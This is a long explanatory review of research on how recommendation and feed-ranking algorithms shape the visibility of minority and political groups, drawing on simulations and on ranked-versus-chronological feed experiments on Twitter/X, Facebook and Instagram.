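In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) systematically varied the homophily of both groups in simulated networks of 1,000 accounts, usually with a 30% minority. In each of 30 rounds, every account followed one suggested account and dropped a random one, which kept the total number of follows constant. They measured the minority's visibility as its share of the top 10% of accounts by PageRank.

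| Suggestion method | How it chooses accounts | Change in the minority's visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised PageRank | Random walks that keep returning to the user | Usually close to zero, with more large losses than gains |
| Who-to-Follow | Accounts followed by the user's circle of trust | Usually close to zero, with more large losses than gains |
| Two-hops | Friends of friends | Usually close to zero, with more large losses than gains |
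| Common-followed | People who follow the same accounts as the user | Often large, in either direction |
| Node2Vec | Accounts with a similar position in the network | Small, in either direction |

For the first three methods, the losses were largest when both groups were heterophilic. But when the majority is heterophilic, a minority usually starts with a larger share of top places than of accounts, so a loss can bring the two shares closer together.

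When both groups had a homophily of 0.8, the same three methods strengthened connections to the majority and reduced the minority's visibility, in line with the glass ceiling model. When the majority's homophily was 0.7 and the minority's was 0.9, these methods could increase the minority's visibility. Node2Vec was also the only method that made follower counts more equal between individuals, perhaps because accounts can have similar positions in the network without being popular.

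These simulations used artificial networks and assumed that users accepted every suggestion, so evidence on how people respond to suggestions has to come from a real platform. Ferrara (2026) includes the same study in a doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, and argues more generally that optimising for accuracy or efficiency can concentrate visibility when a network already contains social divisions.

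### What happened when Twitter introduced suggestions

Twitter launched its "Who to Follow" feature on 30 July 2010 and gave it to all users within about a week. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before this rollout with the four weeks after. New follows rose from an average of 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million.

Accounts of all sizes gained followers faster after Twitter began suggesting accounts to users. The rate rose by about 15% for accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers and by about 50% for those with at least 100,000. Since the jump was sudden and Twitter released no other major product at the time, the suggestions probably caused most of it. However, the study had no comparison group of randomly chosen users who received no suggestions, so it can't rule out every other explanation.

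One might expect that Twitter simply suggested popular accounts too often. Su and colleagues instead found that friend-of-friend systems suggest accounts roughly in proportion to their followers. They proved this for networks where links are random apart from how many each account has. In such a network, a two-step walk ends at a given account with a probability close to:

followers of the account ÷ all follows in the network

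Data from 2015 roughly fitted this rule. The most popular accounts were suggested less often per follower than others, probably because Twitter had adjusted its system to promote variety.

Popular accounts benefited more because they had been growing more slowly. Before the launch, accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers grew by about 0.3% a day and those with over a million by about 0.1%. If suggestions add 0.05 percentage points to both, the smaller accounts grow 17% faster and the largest grow 50% faster. Users also responded more to well-known names, accepting suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as average in the 2015 data.

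The study didn't compare demographic groups, so it provides no direct evidence on minorities. It does suggest how a group with few very popular accounts could get a smaller share of new followers. Suppose group A gains 1,000 followers a day through ordinary accounts and another 1,000 through very popular ones, while group B gains 1,000 and 200. If suggestions raise the gains of ordinary accounts by 15% and those of very popular accounts by 50%, A's daily total rises from 2,000 to 2,650 and B's from 1,200 to 1,450. Group B gains followers 21% faster than before, but its share of new followers falls from 37.5% to 35.4%.

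Homophily could add to this loss. The proof by Su and colleagues does not account for it, but in the earlier example with a 30% minority, friend-of-friend suggestions gave the minority slightly less than its share of existing follows. Testing this on a real platform would require data on who received each suggestion, whether they accepted it, and which groups the recipient and the suggested person belonged to.

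*Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* found in simulations that the effects of account suggestions can persist after the suggestions are switched off, partly because suggested links influence which other links people form on their own. An account that gained 50 followers through suggestions, for example, would still appear on those followers' lists, where others could find it and follow it too. Switching suggestions off for a while would therefore not be an adequate test of their effects.

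## How engagement prediction can favour a group without knowing who belongs to it

Account suggestions affect a group through its connections. Ranking can also affect it through a model's predictions of how viewers will respond to its members' posts, even if the platform has no record of who belongs to the group. The argument has four steps:

1. Viewers respond differently to posts by different groups.
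2. The platform trains a model on past responses and ranks posts by the responses it predicts.
3. The model's inputs include proxies, which are signals that don't name a group but are correlated with membership in it.
4. The model can therefore predict weaker responses to one group's posts, and deleting the group label from its inputs won't prevent this.

### How viewers respond to different groups

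Groups may post different things, so like counts alone can't show that viewers respond to an author's group. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by attaching random names to film recommendations. The names suggested a race and a gender, and 981 Americans each chose four films. Participants picked about 17% to 18% of the films recommended by someone outside their own group. With plenty of time, they were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the name suggested their own group, a difference that could be due to chance. Under a fast countdown, the difference was 3.1 points, which is much less likely to be due to chance. A second experiment with 753 white men found differences of less than one point, too small to distinguish from zero.

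Responses also appear to be unequal on real platforms. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed over 10 million posts on seven platforms in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* and found that news from a platform's dominant political side gets more engagement there. The analysis doesn't isolate the effect of political side, since the two sides' news may differ in other ways.

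A group could gain exposure from people who dislike it if a model counts their angry replies as engagement. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* reports that posts about political opponents attract engagement on Facebook and Twitter, though this is only a correlation.

### From responses to rankings

Agan and colleagues trained one model on the rushed film choices and another on the unhurried ones. Each model then ranked films for participants whose choices it had not been trained on. The model trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than other recommendations on average, and the model trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher. In the experiment with white men, the gaps were 3.3 and 1.9 places, although the men's choices had shown no clear preference.

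A model can turn a slight preference into a clear ranking because its predictions leave out random variation. Suppose people choose 20% of films from their own group and 17% of the rest. If someone considers one film of each kind, they choose only the own-group film 16.6% of the time, only the other film 13.6% of the time, and both or neither 69.8% of the time. But a model whose only input was the group would predict 20% for every own-group film and 17% for every other film, so it would rank all the own-group films first. Adding information about genre or ratings makes the predictions for the two kinds of film overlap, which weakens the effect.

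Averaging also spreads the effects of some viewers' bias to others. If some viewers avoid some of a group's posts, the model may lower its predictions for all of the group's posts and show fewer of them to viewers who have no such bias. This affects newcomers most because the model has little other data about them.

These models received the recommender's race and gender as inputs, so the experiment doesn't test what happens without them.

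### Proxies

One response is to hide the group label during training, which Escobedo et al. (2024) call "fairness through unawareness" in *Making Alice Appear Like Bob*. This works poorly if the model can combine other signals to infer the group. Suppose a platform doesn't store gender, but each signal it does have, such as following a certain account, points to the right gender 60% of the time. If the signals are independent, a majority vote of 11 of them is right 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98% of the time. Real signals overlap, so a platform would need more of them for the same accuracy, but a large platform has many.

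Facebook provided a real test when it removed such labels from an advertising tool. Advertisers could upload a list of people, and the tool found other users who resembled them. After a lawsuit over housing discrimination, Facebook agreed in 2019 to build a version for housing, job and credit ads that ignored age, gender, ZIP code and several other profile fields. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) gave both versions the same lists of 10,000 New York voters and ran the same ad to the resulting audiences.

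| People on the uploaded list | Audience with the original tool | Audience with the tool that ignored gender |
|---|---|---|
| Only women | 96.1% women | 91.2% women |
| Only men | Over 99% men | Over 95% men |

Removing the label made a difference of only about five points, because online behaviour contained enough information to reproduce the pattern. Sapiezynski and colleagues don't think Facebook built the new version incorrectly.

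Recommender systems represent users as lists of numbers, like Lena's in the example from X, and these lists can contain the same kind of information. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) explains that a model can work out a user's gender or ethnicity from such a list even if nobody provided that information.

The Facebook test shows that proxies are available, but not that any feed uses them to rank authors. The tool was built to choose an ad's viewers by finding people similar to those on a one-sided list. But a feed may not need to infer anyone's group. If viewers have responded less to a woman's posts because she is a woman, the likes on those posts already reflect that bias, and a model can learn from them without being given her gender or inferring it. A platform can therefore truthfully say, as LinkedIn does,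 that it doesn't use gender, and still have a gender gap.

Meta, Facebook's owner, later tried adjusting results instead of inputs. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, it introduced a system to reduce differences in which groups see housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced these differences but made it more expensive to reach each person.

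### A test audience of 100 users

Differences in response can produce a large gap even with no model at all. Suppose a platform first shows each post to 100 users, 80 from the majority and 20 from the minority. Users like 10% of posts by their own group and 5% of posts by the other. The expected numbers of likes are:

- majority author: 80 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.05 = 9
- minority author: 20 × 0.10 + 80 × 0.05 = 6

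Both groups favour their own members equally, but minority authors get fewer likes because most of the people who see their posts belong to the majority.

Suppose a post needs nine likes for wider distribution. Because the number of likes varies by chance, about 55% of majority posts and about 15% of minority posts pass. Majority posts have 1.5 times the expected likes of minority posts, but 3.8 times the pass rate. With a threshold of five likes, 95% of majority posts and 72% of minority posts would pass.

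A second test widens the gap. The table compares two versions of it, both of which require the same like rate of 9%.

| | Majority posts | Minority posts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the first test | 55% | 15% |
| Also pass a second test with 100 new users | 30% | 2% |
| Also pass a second test with 1,000 new users | 28% | 0.0015% |

Minority posts are much less likely to pass the larger test because luck has less effect on the result. Every minority post in this example has an underlying like rate of 6%. Such a post needs some luck to get at least nine likes from 100 people, but it would get at least 90 from 1,000 only about once in 10,000 tries.

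The gap shrinks if platforms personalise the test audience by choosing users who liked similar posts before, because in this example those users would often belong to the author's own group. The next table is again based on a single test with 100 users and a threshold of nine likes.

| How the platform chooses test users | Majority posts that pass | Minority posts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 55% | 15% |
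| Half at random, half from the author's group | 62% | 41% |
| All from the author's group | 68% | 68% |

In the last row, the pass rates are equal but the potential audiences differ. If the platform has 100,000 users and keeps showing posts only to the author's own group, a majority post can reach 80,000 people and a minority post 20,000. If everyone writes one post a day and sees 50, the average post in either group still gets 50 views, because minority posts compete with fewer others. The minority is at a disadvantage because its most popular posts can't reach as many people, and almost nobody outside the group sees any of its posts.

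### When viewers like the posts equally

A group can also lose exposure for posts that everyone likes equally, if viewers respond differently to its other posts. Akpinar and Fazelpour (2024), in *Authenticity and exclusion*, simulated this for researchers who use social media for work. Of the 1,000 simulated users, 80% belonged to a majority group and 20% to a minority. Both groups were equally interested in professional posts, but each also liked a topic, such as a kind of music or television, that interested the other much less. People mostly followed members of their own group.

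Akpinar and Fazelpour modelled their ranking system on Real Graph, Twitter software that predicted how likely one user was to engage with another. It gave higher scores to authors who shared contacts and interests with the viewer, or whose posts the viewer had engaged with before. A majority user who skipped a colleague's posts about music would therefore also see fewer of that colleague's posts about research.

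In this simulation, the platform recommended minority users' professional posts 72% as often as those of majority users. This disadvantage grew over time with the Real Graph ranking. It also existed when the feed chose posts at random or by topic, but it didn't grow.

Most of the average shortfall seems to come from the follower network. With the simulation's settings, a majority user has about 320 majority and 20 minority followers, and a minority user has about 80 majority and 100 minority followers. Majority users follow about 340 accounts each and minority users about 180. If each viewer got one random post from the accounts they followed, the expected views per author would be:

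- majority author: 320/340 + 20/180 = 1.05
- minority author: 80/340 + 100/180 = 0.79

The ratio is 0.75, only slightly above the 0.72 in the simulation. Ranking had a larger effect on who saw the posts. Majority users would account for about 30% of the views of minority authors' posts in the random feed (80/340 ÷ 0.79), but they received only 15% of the recommendations of minority users' professional posts with the Real Graph ranking.

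The pattern was similar for the topic that interested the minority most. Minority users wrote about half of the posts on it, but only 5% of those the platform recommended to majority users. Based on the follower network alone, the share would have been about 20%.

In Akpinar and Fazelpour's simulation, minority users who were more interested in the majority's topic had their professional posts recommended to the majority somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.14), and those more interested in their own group's topic less often (−0.23). Akpinar and Fazelpour see this as an incentive to assimilate, but the simulated users couldn't respond to it because their interests and connections never changed. The feed showed only posts from followed accounts, and the results depend on giving past interactions enough weight in the ranking.

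### What people engage with and what they say they want

One could defend these gaps as the result of viewers' preferences if engagement simply showed what people want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing participants' ranked and chronological Twitter feeds. Participants answered whether they wanted to see tweets like each one shown, scored as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. The survey mixed the two feeds, so participants didn't know which one a tweet came from.

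The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| How readers felt about their opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
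| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Users wanted the tweets in the ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed overall, but they wanted its political tweets less. Each person's two feeds started from the same follow list, so whom they followed can't explain the difference. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study compares kinds of tweets, but a later reanalysis of the same data compares accounts.

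Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less hostile than Twitter's ranked feed, mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed also included fewer tweets from political opponents, so ranking by stated preference could reduce a political group's exposure among people who disagree with it.

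Agan and colleagues found the reverse on Facebook, where the feed favoured posts by friends of the user's own race or religion. Their assistants watched over Zoom as 662 American users opened Facebook, recorded the first 60 posts in each feed, and asked the users how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. Among posts with similar ratings, Facebook placed those by friends of the user's own race higher. Posts by same-race friends in the lowest quarter of ratings ranked nearly as high as posts by other friends in the next quarter up. The same pattern appeared among Hindu and Muslim users in India, with religion in place of race. Ranking posts by users' ratings would have reduced this favouritism.

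The researchers found no detectable favouritism in the order of Facebook's friend suggestions, which they recorded for 436 of the Americans. They think this is because people choose friends more carefully than they react to posts, so the training data reflect fewer snap judgements. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since friend suggestions and News Feed differ in other ways. A rating from 1 to 7 is an imprecise measure of preference, so some of the gap in News Feed may reflect preferences that the ratings missed. Because the researchers recorded only the first 60 items, they couldn't tell whether Facebook had left out some friends' posts or possible friends.

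### Posts that conflict with readers' values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the gap between what people engage with and what they want can be larger for one political group than for another. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A browser extension collected each user's ranked feed and the posts from accounts they followed. The researchers used a language model to identify the values each post expressed, then estimated which values made a followed account's post more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

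They then compared these results with each person's own ranking of the values, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

| Compared with users' own values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | No difference between parties | No difference between parties |
| Values that ranking amplified | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
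| Values that ranking amplified, second study | Not given | −0.20 | 0.04 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but ranking favoured the posts in which those accounts expressed other values. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in the second study it disappeared for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values, but Democrats replied slightly more to posts that didn't (a correlation of −0.07, compared with 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X weights them heavily.

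The August 2026 weights show how this could work. Suppose Lena likes 15% of the gardening posts she sees and never replies to them. With a weight of 0.5 on a like, such a post scores 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. She never likes posts by a politician she can't stand, but she replies to 2% of them. With a weight of 5 on a reply, they score 0.02 × 5 = 0.100 and rank higher. Each reply also adds to the history from which the model learns. Lena could counteract this by marking some of the politician's posts as "not interested". Because that action has a weight of −43.2, doing so for more than about one in 1,700 of them would put them below the gardening posts. (The study's data come from 2024, when X used different weights.)

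The evidence for the mismatch is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The study collected 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, so a share of 6.8% would be only about 65 replies. If Democrats rank tradition and security lower, a feed that promoted those values to everyone would also fit Democrats' values less well, even if it made no use of their replies. Epstein and colleagues say that future research must test the mechanism causally. Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that X may also simply have more right-wing content.

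Some coverage went beyond the results. The study measured the values in posts, not whether they enraged anyone, so "ragebait" is an interpretation. Stanford HAI's news article *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the study found the opposite for likes and reposts.

X may have changed since then. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the platform now recommends such content about a tenth as often, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one from Engadget. The Chinese report includes no data to support this.

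The study groups readers, so it doesn't show which authors gained exposure. If Democrats' replies do push Republican politicians' posts higher in Democrats' feeds, those politicians would gain attention from people who oppose them.

### How creators adapt

The examples so far have treated what people post as fixed. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people also learn from ranking what spreads, and gradually change what they post. The paper is a commentary and does not measure this effect on creators. The two experiments it opens with measured effects on readers. Changing Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election altered what people saw, but had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. On X, the ranked feed increased engagement and shifted some political opinions.

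Milli and colleagues point out that their comparison of the ranked and chronological feeds would understate the total effect of ranking if people have learned to write angrier posts because these do well. The chronological feed would then contain more anger too.

Adaptation by authors could narrow or widen the gap between groups. Minority authors might write more about the majority's interests, which could increase their exposure but would leave fewer posts about the minority's interests. They might also stop posting. Suppose that in the test-audience example every author posts once a month, and each month 10% of those whose post fails the first test quit for good. About 45% of majority posts and 85% of minority posts fail, so the number of active authors falls by 4.5% a month in the majority and 8.5% in the minority. After a year, the minority's share of posts has dropped from 20% to 13%.

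A researcher who then used a chronological feed as the baseline would start from 13%, so the amplification ratio would leave out the seven percentage points the minority had already lost.

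## Political groups on X, Facebook and Instagram, measured against chronological feeds

The mechanisms described so far could favour either side in politics. Researchers have compared ranked feeds with chronological ones on Twitter (now X), Facebook and Instagram to find out which side gains in practice.

### Twitter's own experiment in 2020

The largest of these studies is by Huszár and colleagues, who worked for Twitter or advised it. Their control group was the random 1% of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds* puts this group at 11.6 million accounts. Many were dormant, and nearly 2 million were active on a given day.

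The researchers tracked posts from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between 1 April and 15 August 2020. They counted a user as reached if at least half of a post stayed on the screen for half a second. For each party and day, they calculated:

amplification = (ranked-feed users reached + 1) ÷ (4 × control users reached + 4) − 1

The 4 adjusts for the sample of ranked-feed users being four times as large as the control group, and the added numbers prevent division by zero. For example, if a party reached 6,000 ranked-feed users and 1,000 control users, its amplification was 6,001 ÷ 4,004 − 1, or about 50%.

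In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing party. The exception was Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was largest in Canada and the United Kingdom:

| Country | Main left-wing party | Main right-wing party | Right's gain relative to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 43% | 167% | 2.67 ÷ 1.43 = 1.87 |
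| United Kingdom | 112% | 176% | 2.76 ÷ 2.12 = 1.30 |

Every party reached more people in the ranked feed, so the last column matters most. Being in government doesn't explain the pattern, since the Conservatives governed in the United Kingdom but were in opposition in Canada. Far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate parties in the same country.

These results apply to whole parties. Some individual politicians were amplified by up to 400%, while others reached fewer people in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, they found no statistically significant link between party and amplification.

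One reason is that politicians' audiences overlap, as in the earlier example of two parties with two politicians each. Another is that a party's combined reach depends mostly on its best-known members, whereas a comparison of individuals counts everyone equally. For example, a party's leader might reach 1,000 users in the chronological feed and 3,000 in the ranked one, while its other nine politicians reach ten users each in both feeds, with no overlap between audiences. The party's reach would rise from 1,090 to 3,090, an amplification of 183%, but nine of its ten politicians would have an amplification of 0%.

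Huszár and colleagues also studied links to American news sites and found much smaller differences. Ranking amplified strongly right-leaning sites slightly more than strongly left-leaning ones, but the details depended on which of two organisations had rated the sites' politics.

The comparison probably understates the effect of ranking for two reasons besides the retweets mentioned earlier. Users who switched from the ranked feed to the newest posts still counted as ranked-feed users, which made the two groups more alike. The control group also still got "Who to follow" suggestions, so algorithms had some influence on its chronological feed.

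### The same users' two feeds in February 2023

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* covers Twitter just after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, using the paired feeds that Milli and colleagues collected from 806 Americans between 11 and 27 February 2023. More than three quarters of the participants leaned left, so the paper matched the 188 who leaned right with 188 similar people who leaned left. It classified an account as left- or right-leaning according to which of these participants followed it.

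Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179. Right-leaning commentators such as Jack Posobiec also gained. The accounts that lost most included the satirical site The Onion and several news organisations, among them the Associated Press and the New York Times.

Right-leaning accounts gained visibility regardless of which party the reader supported. The table compares how often these accounts appeared in the ranked feed with their share of the accounts that participants followed. It covers all 806 participants, and the shares come from the study's published counts.

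| Readers | Right-leaning share of followed accounts | Right-leaning share of ranked feed | Relative change, right-leaning accounts | Relative change, left-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 7% | 14% | +105% | −14% |
| Independents | 22% | 29% | +31% | −20% |
| Republicans | 50% | 57% | +13% | −28% |

The share of right-leaning accounts rose by about seven percentage points in every row. The relative change was largest among Democrats, where the share doubled, because they followed so few such accounts to begin with. Right-leaning accounts also gained in the comparison with the chronological feed.

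*Rabble-Rousers* then looked for an explanation in the differences between these accounts, using the 2,667 accounts that at least three of the matched participants followed.

| | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | 671 | 1,408 | 588 |
| Musk had replied to or retweeted them | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Average share of posts that stirred up conflict | 22% | 12% | 30% |
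| Legacy-verified | 12% | 20% | 11% |

Legacy-verified accounts here are those of businesses and government officials, not accounts that paid for verification through Twitter Blue. A language model classified posts by whether they stirred up conflict, and its labels agreed only moderately well with a human's labels for 200 of them.

The researchers used a regression to estimate how each account characteristic related to the change in the number of participants who saw an account, holding the other characteristics constant. Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted gained 1.5 more participants out of 376 than other accounts, or about 4 per 1,000. Accounts that posted more conflict also gained exposure. Legacy-verified accounts lost exposure relative to unverified ones, while paying for Twitter Blue made no detectable difference.

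After these adjustments, right-leaning accounts no longer did better than neutral ones. *Rabble-Rousers* concludes that they probably gained because of conflict and Musk's attention, not their politics. But left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones, so some of the gap between left and right appears unexplained. Legacy verification can't explain much of that gap, because nearly equal shares of left-leaning and right-leaning accounts had it.

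Musk's attention is also awkward to adjust for. He may have replied to accounts because the ranked feed had already shown them to him, in which case his replies would be partly a result of their amplification. And if his replies did increase an account's exposure, his choice of whom to answer was one way the platform's owner favoured the right. Adjusting for his replies identifies that route, but the advantage is still political. The regression shows only correlations, and it explained only about a quarter of the variation between accounts.

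### What people saw on X in summer 2023

X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so outside researchers could run a randomised experiment without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. Their main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% of them had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

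Several hundred participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. A language model classified the posts.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | 1.03 |
| By conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% | 1.31 |
| By liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% | 1.25 |
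| By conservative news outlets | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.41 |
| By liberal news outlets | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.44 |
| By any news outlet | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 |
| By entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | 1.22 |

X's ranked feed amplified conservative posts more than liberal ones, but liberal posts still took up nearly twice as much of the feed, probably because 46% of the participants were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans. Someone who counted only the posts in the ranked feed could have concluded that X favoured liberals.

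As in February 2023, conservative posts gained share among readers on both sides, rising from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political posts that Democrats saw and from 52.4% to 54.2% of those that Republicans and Independents saw. Among activists, however, ranking gave a larger boost to those who shared the reader's views.

The amplification figures in this table compare shares of posts. They are not directly comparable with the 2020 party figures, which count people reached.

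### What changed in people's opinions and follow lists

Exposure to conservative posts doesn't necessarily make people more conservative. To measure effects on opinion, Gauthier and colleagues compared people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
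| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed at least one political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. In the middle column, every difference is significant except the one for following activists, which falls just short.

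Switching ranking on had a modest effect, moving opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. The shift seems to have been mainly among Republicans and Independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. Only about 1,200 people had started on the chronological feed, so the estimates are imprecise. The 4.7-point difference in priorities, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 8.7.

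A more targeted change to feeds may affect hostility. Timothy Graham, who studies social media at Queensland University of Technology, describes a 2025 experiment that re-ranked X feeds to reduce antidemocratic and hostile partisan posts. Participants' feelings towards their political opponents moved by more than two points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Gauthier and colleagues think switching ranking off had little effect because people had already followed the accounts it promoted and so kept seeing their posts. After the experiment, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had been given ranking with those of people who had stayed without it. The first group's feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts, an increase of 9 percentage points with a wide margin of error (2.6 to 15.5).

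Lum and Lazovich simulated this problem of inherited followers, and it has now been measured on a real platform. The earlier Twitter studies may therefore have missed part of the right's gain.

The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off could instead reflect differences between the people in the two groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often white and more likely to have a college degree. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to resemble each other, but people who seek out a chronological feed may also differ in ways that a survey doesn't capture.

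### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Two similar experiments on Meta's platforms found large changes in people's feeds but none in their attitudes. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments, which the researchers ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. From late September to late December, a random sample of consenting users got a chronological feed while the others kept the ranked one. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

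NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that participants with ranked feeds spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, and those with chronological feeds spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than the ranked group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79).

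*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives more detail on what Facebook users saw. "Like-minded" sources are on the user's political side, and "cross-cutting" sources are on the other side.

| Type of source | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 48.1% | 53.7% | 1.12 |
| Cross-cutting | 18.7% | 20.7% | 1.11 |

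Facebook's ranking amplified like-minded and cross-cutting content by about the same proportion, while showing less from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. This doesn't show whether the ranking treated conservatives and liberals equally. If it had promoted conservative sources to everyone, conservative readers would have seen more like-minded content and liberal readers more cross-cutting content. Averages over all readers could then look much like those in the table. The Facebook figures therefore can't be compared directly with the party results from Twitter.

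The chronological feed contained more political content than the ranked feed, and its share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two thirds higher. But Facebook users saw almost half as much uncivil content in the chronological feed.

Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarisation over issues, hostility towards the other party, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The samples were several times larger than in the X experiment, so small sample size is unlikely to explain the lack of a significant effect.

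### Objections to the Meta experiments

The best-known objection is that Meta changed the ranked feed during the study, making 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a separate set of Facebook data that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but did not report the emergency changes.

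By a rough calculation, the changes could explain much of this difference but not all of it. The ranked feed had 59.1% as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal ranked feed would have had about 78% as much as the chronological feed (59.1 ÷ 0.76), which is still 22% less. The true correction could be smaller, since the decline that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, nearly six weeks into the experiment. But the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

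An editorial in *Science*, which published the experiment, said that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal. The paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results, but not that the system had changed during the study.

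The objection is weaker for attitudes than for exposure. The emergency measures could have hidden an effect on attitudes only if the content they removed influences attitudes. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), from the same research project, reports an experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no measurable effect on many outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. The experiment took place during the same election, so it doesn't rule out an effect in calmer times or over several years.

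Critics also question the researchers' independence. Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed as its observer, concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", though Iyer reports that Wagner also called the studies rigorous and transparent. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) reject the claim that such studies let industry partners control how variables were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* responds that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate.

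If Meta's classifier mislabelled some sources, it probably made similar mistakes in both feeds, which would tend to make a difference between the feeds look smaller rather than create one. The attitude results depend much less on Meta's labels because they came from surveys.

The experiments also share a limitation with Twitter's, because participants with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. Some participants also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also rank content.

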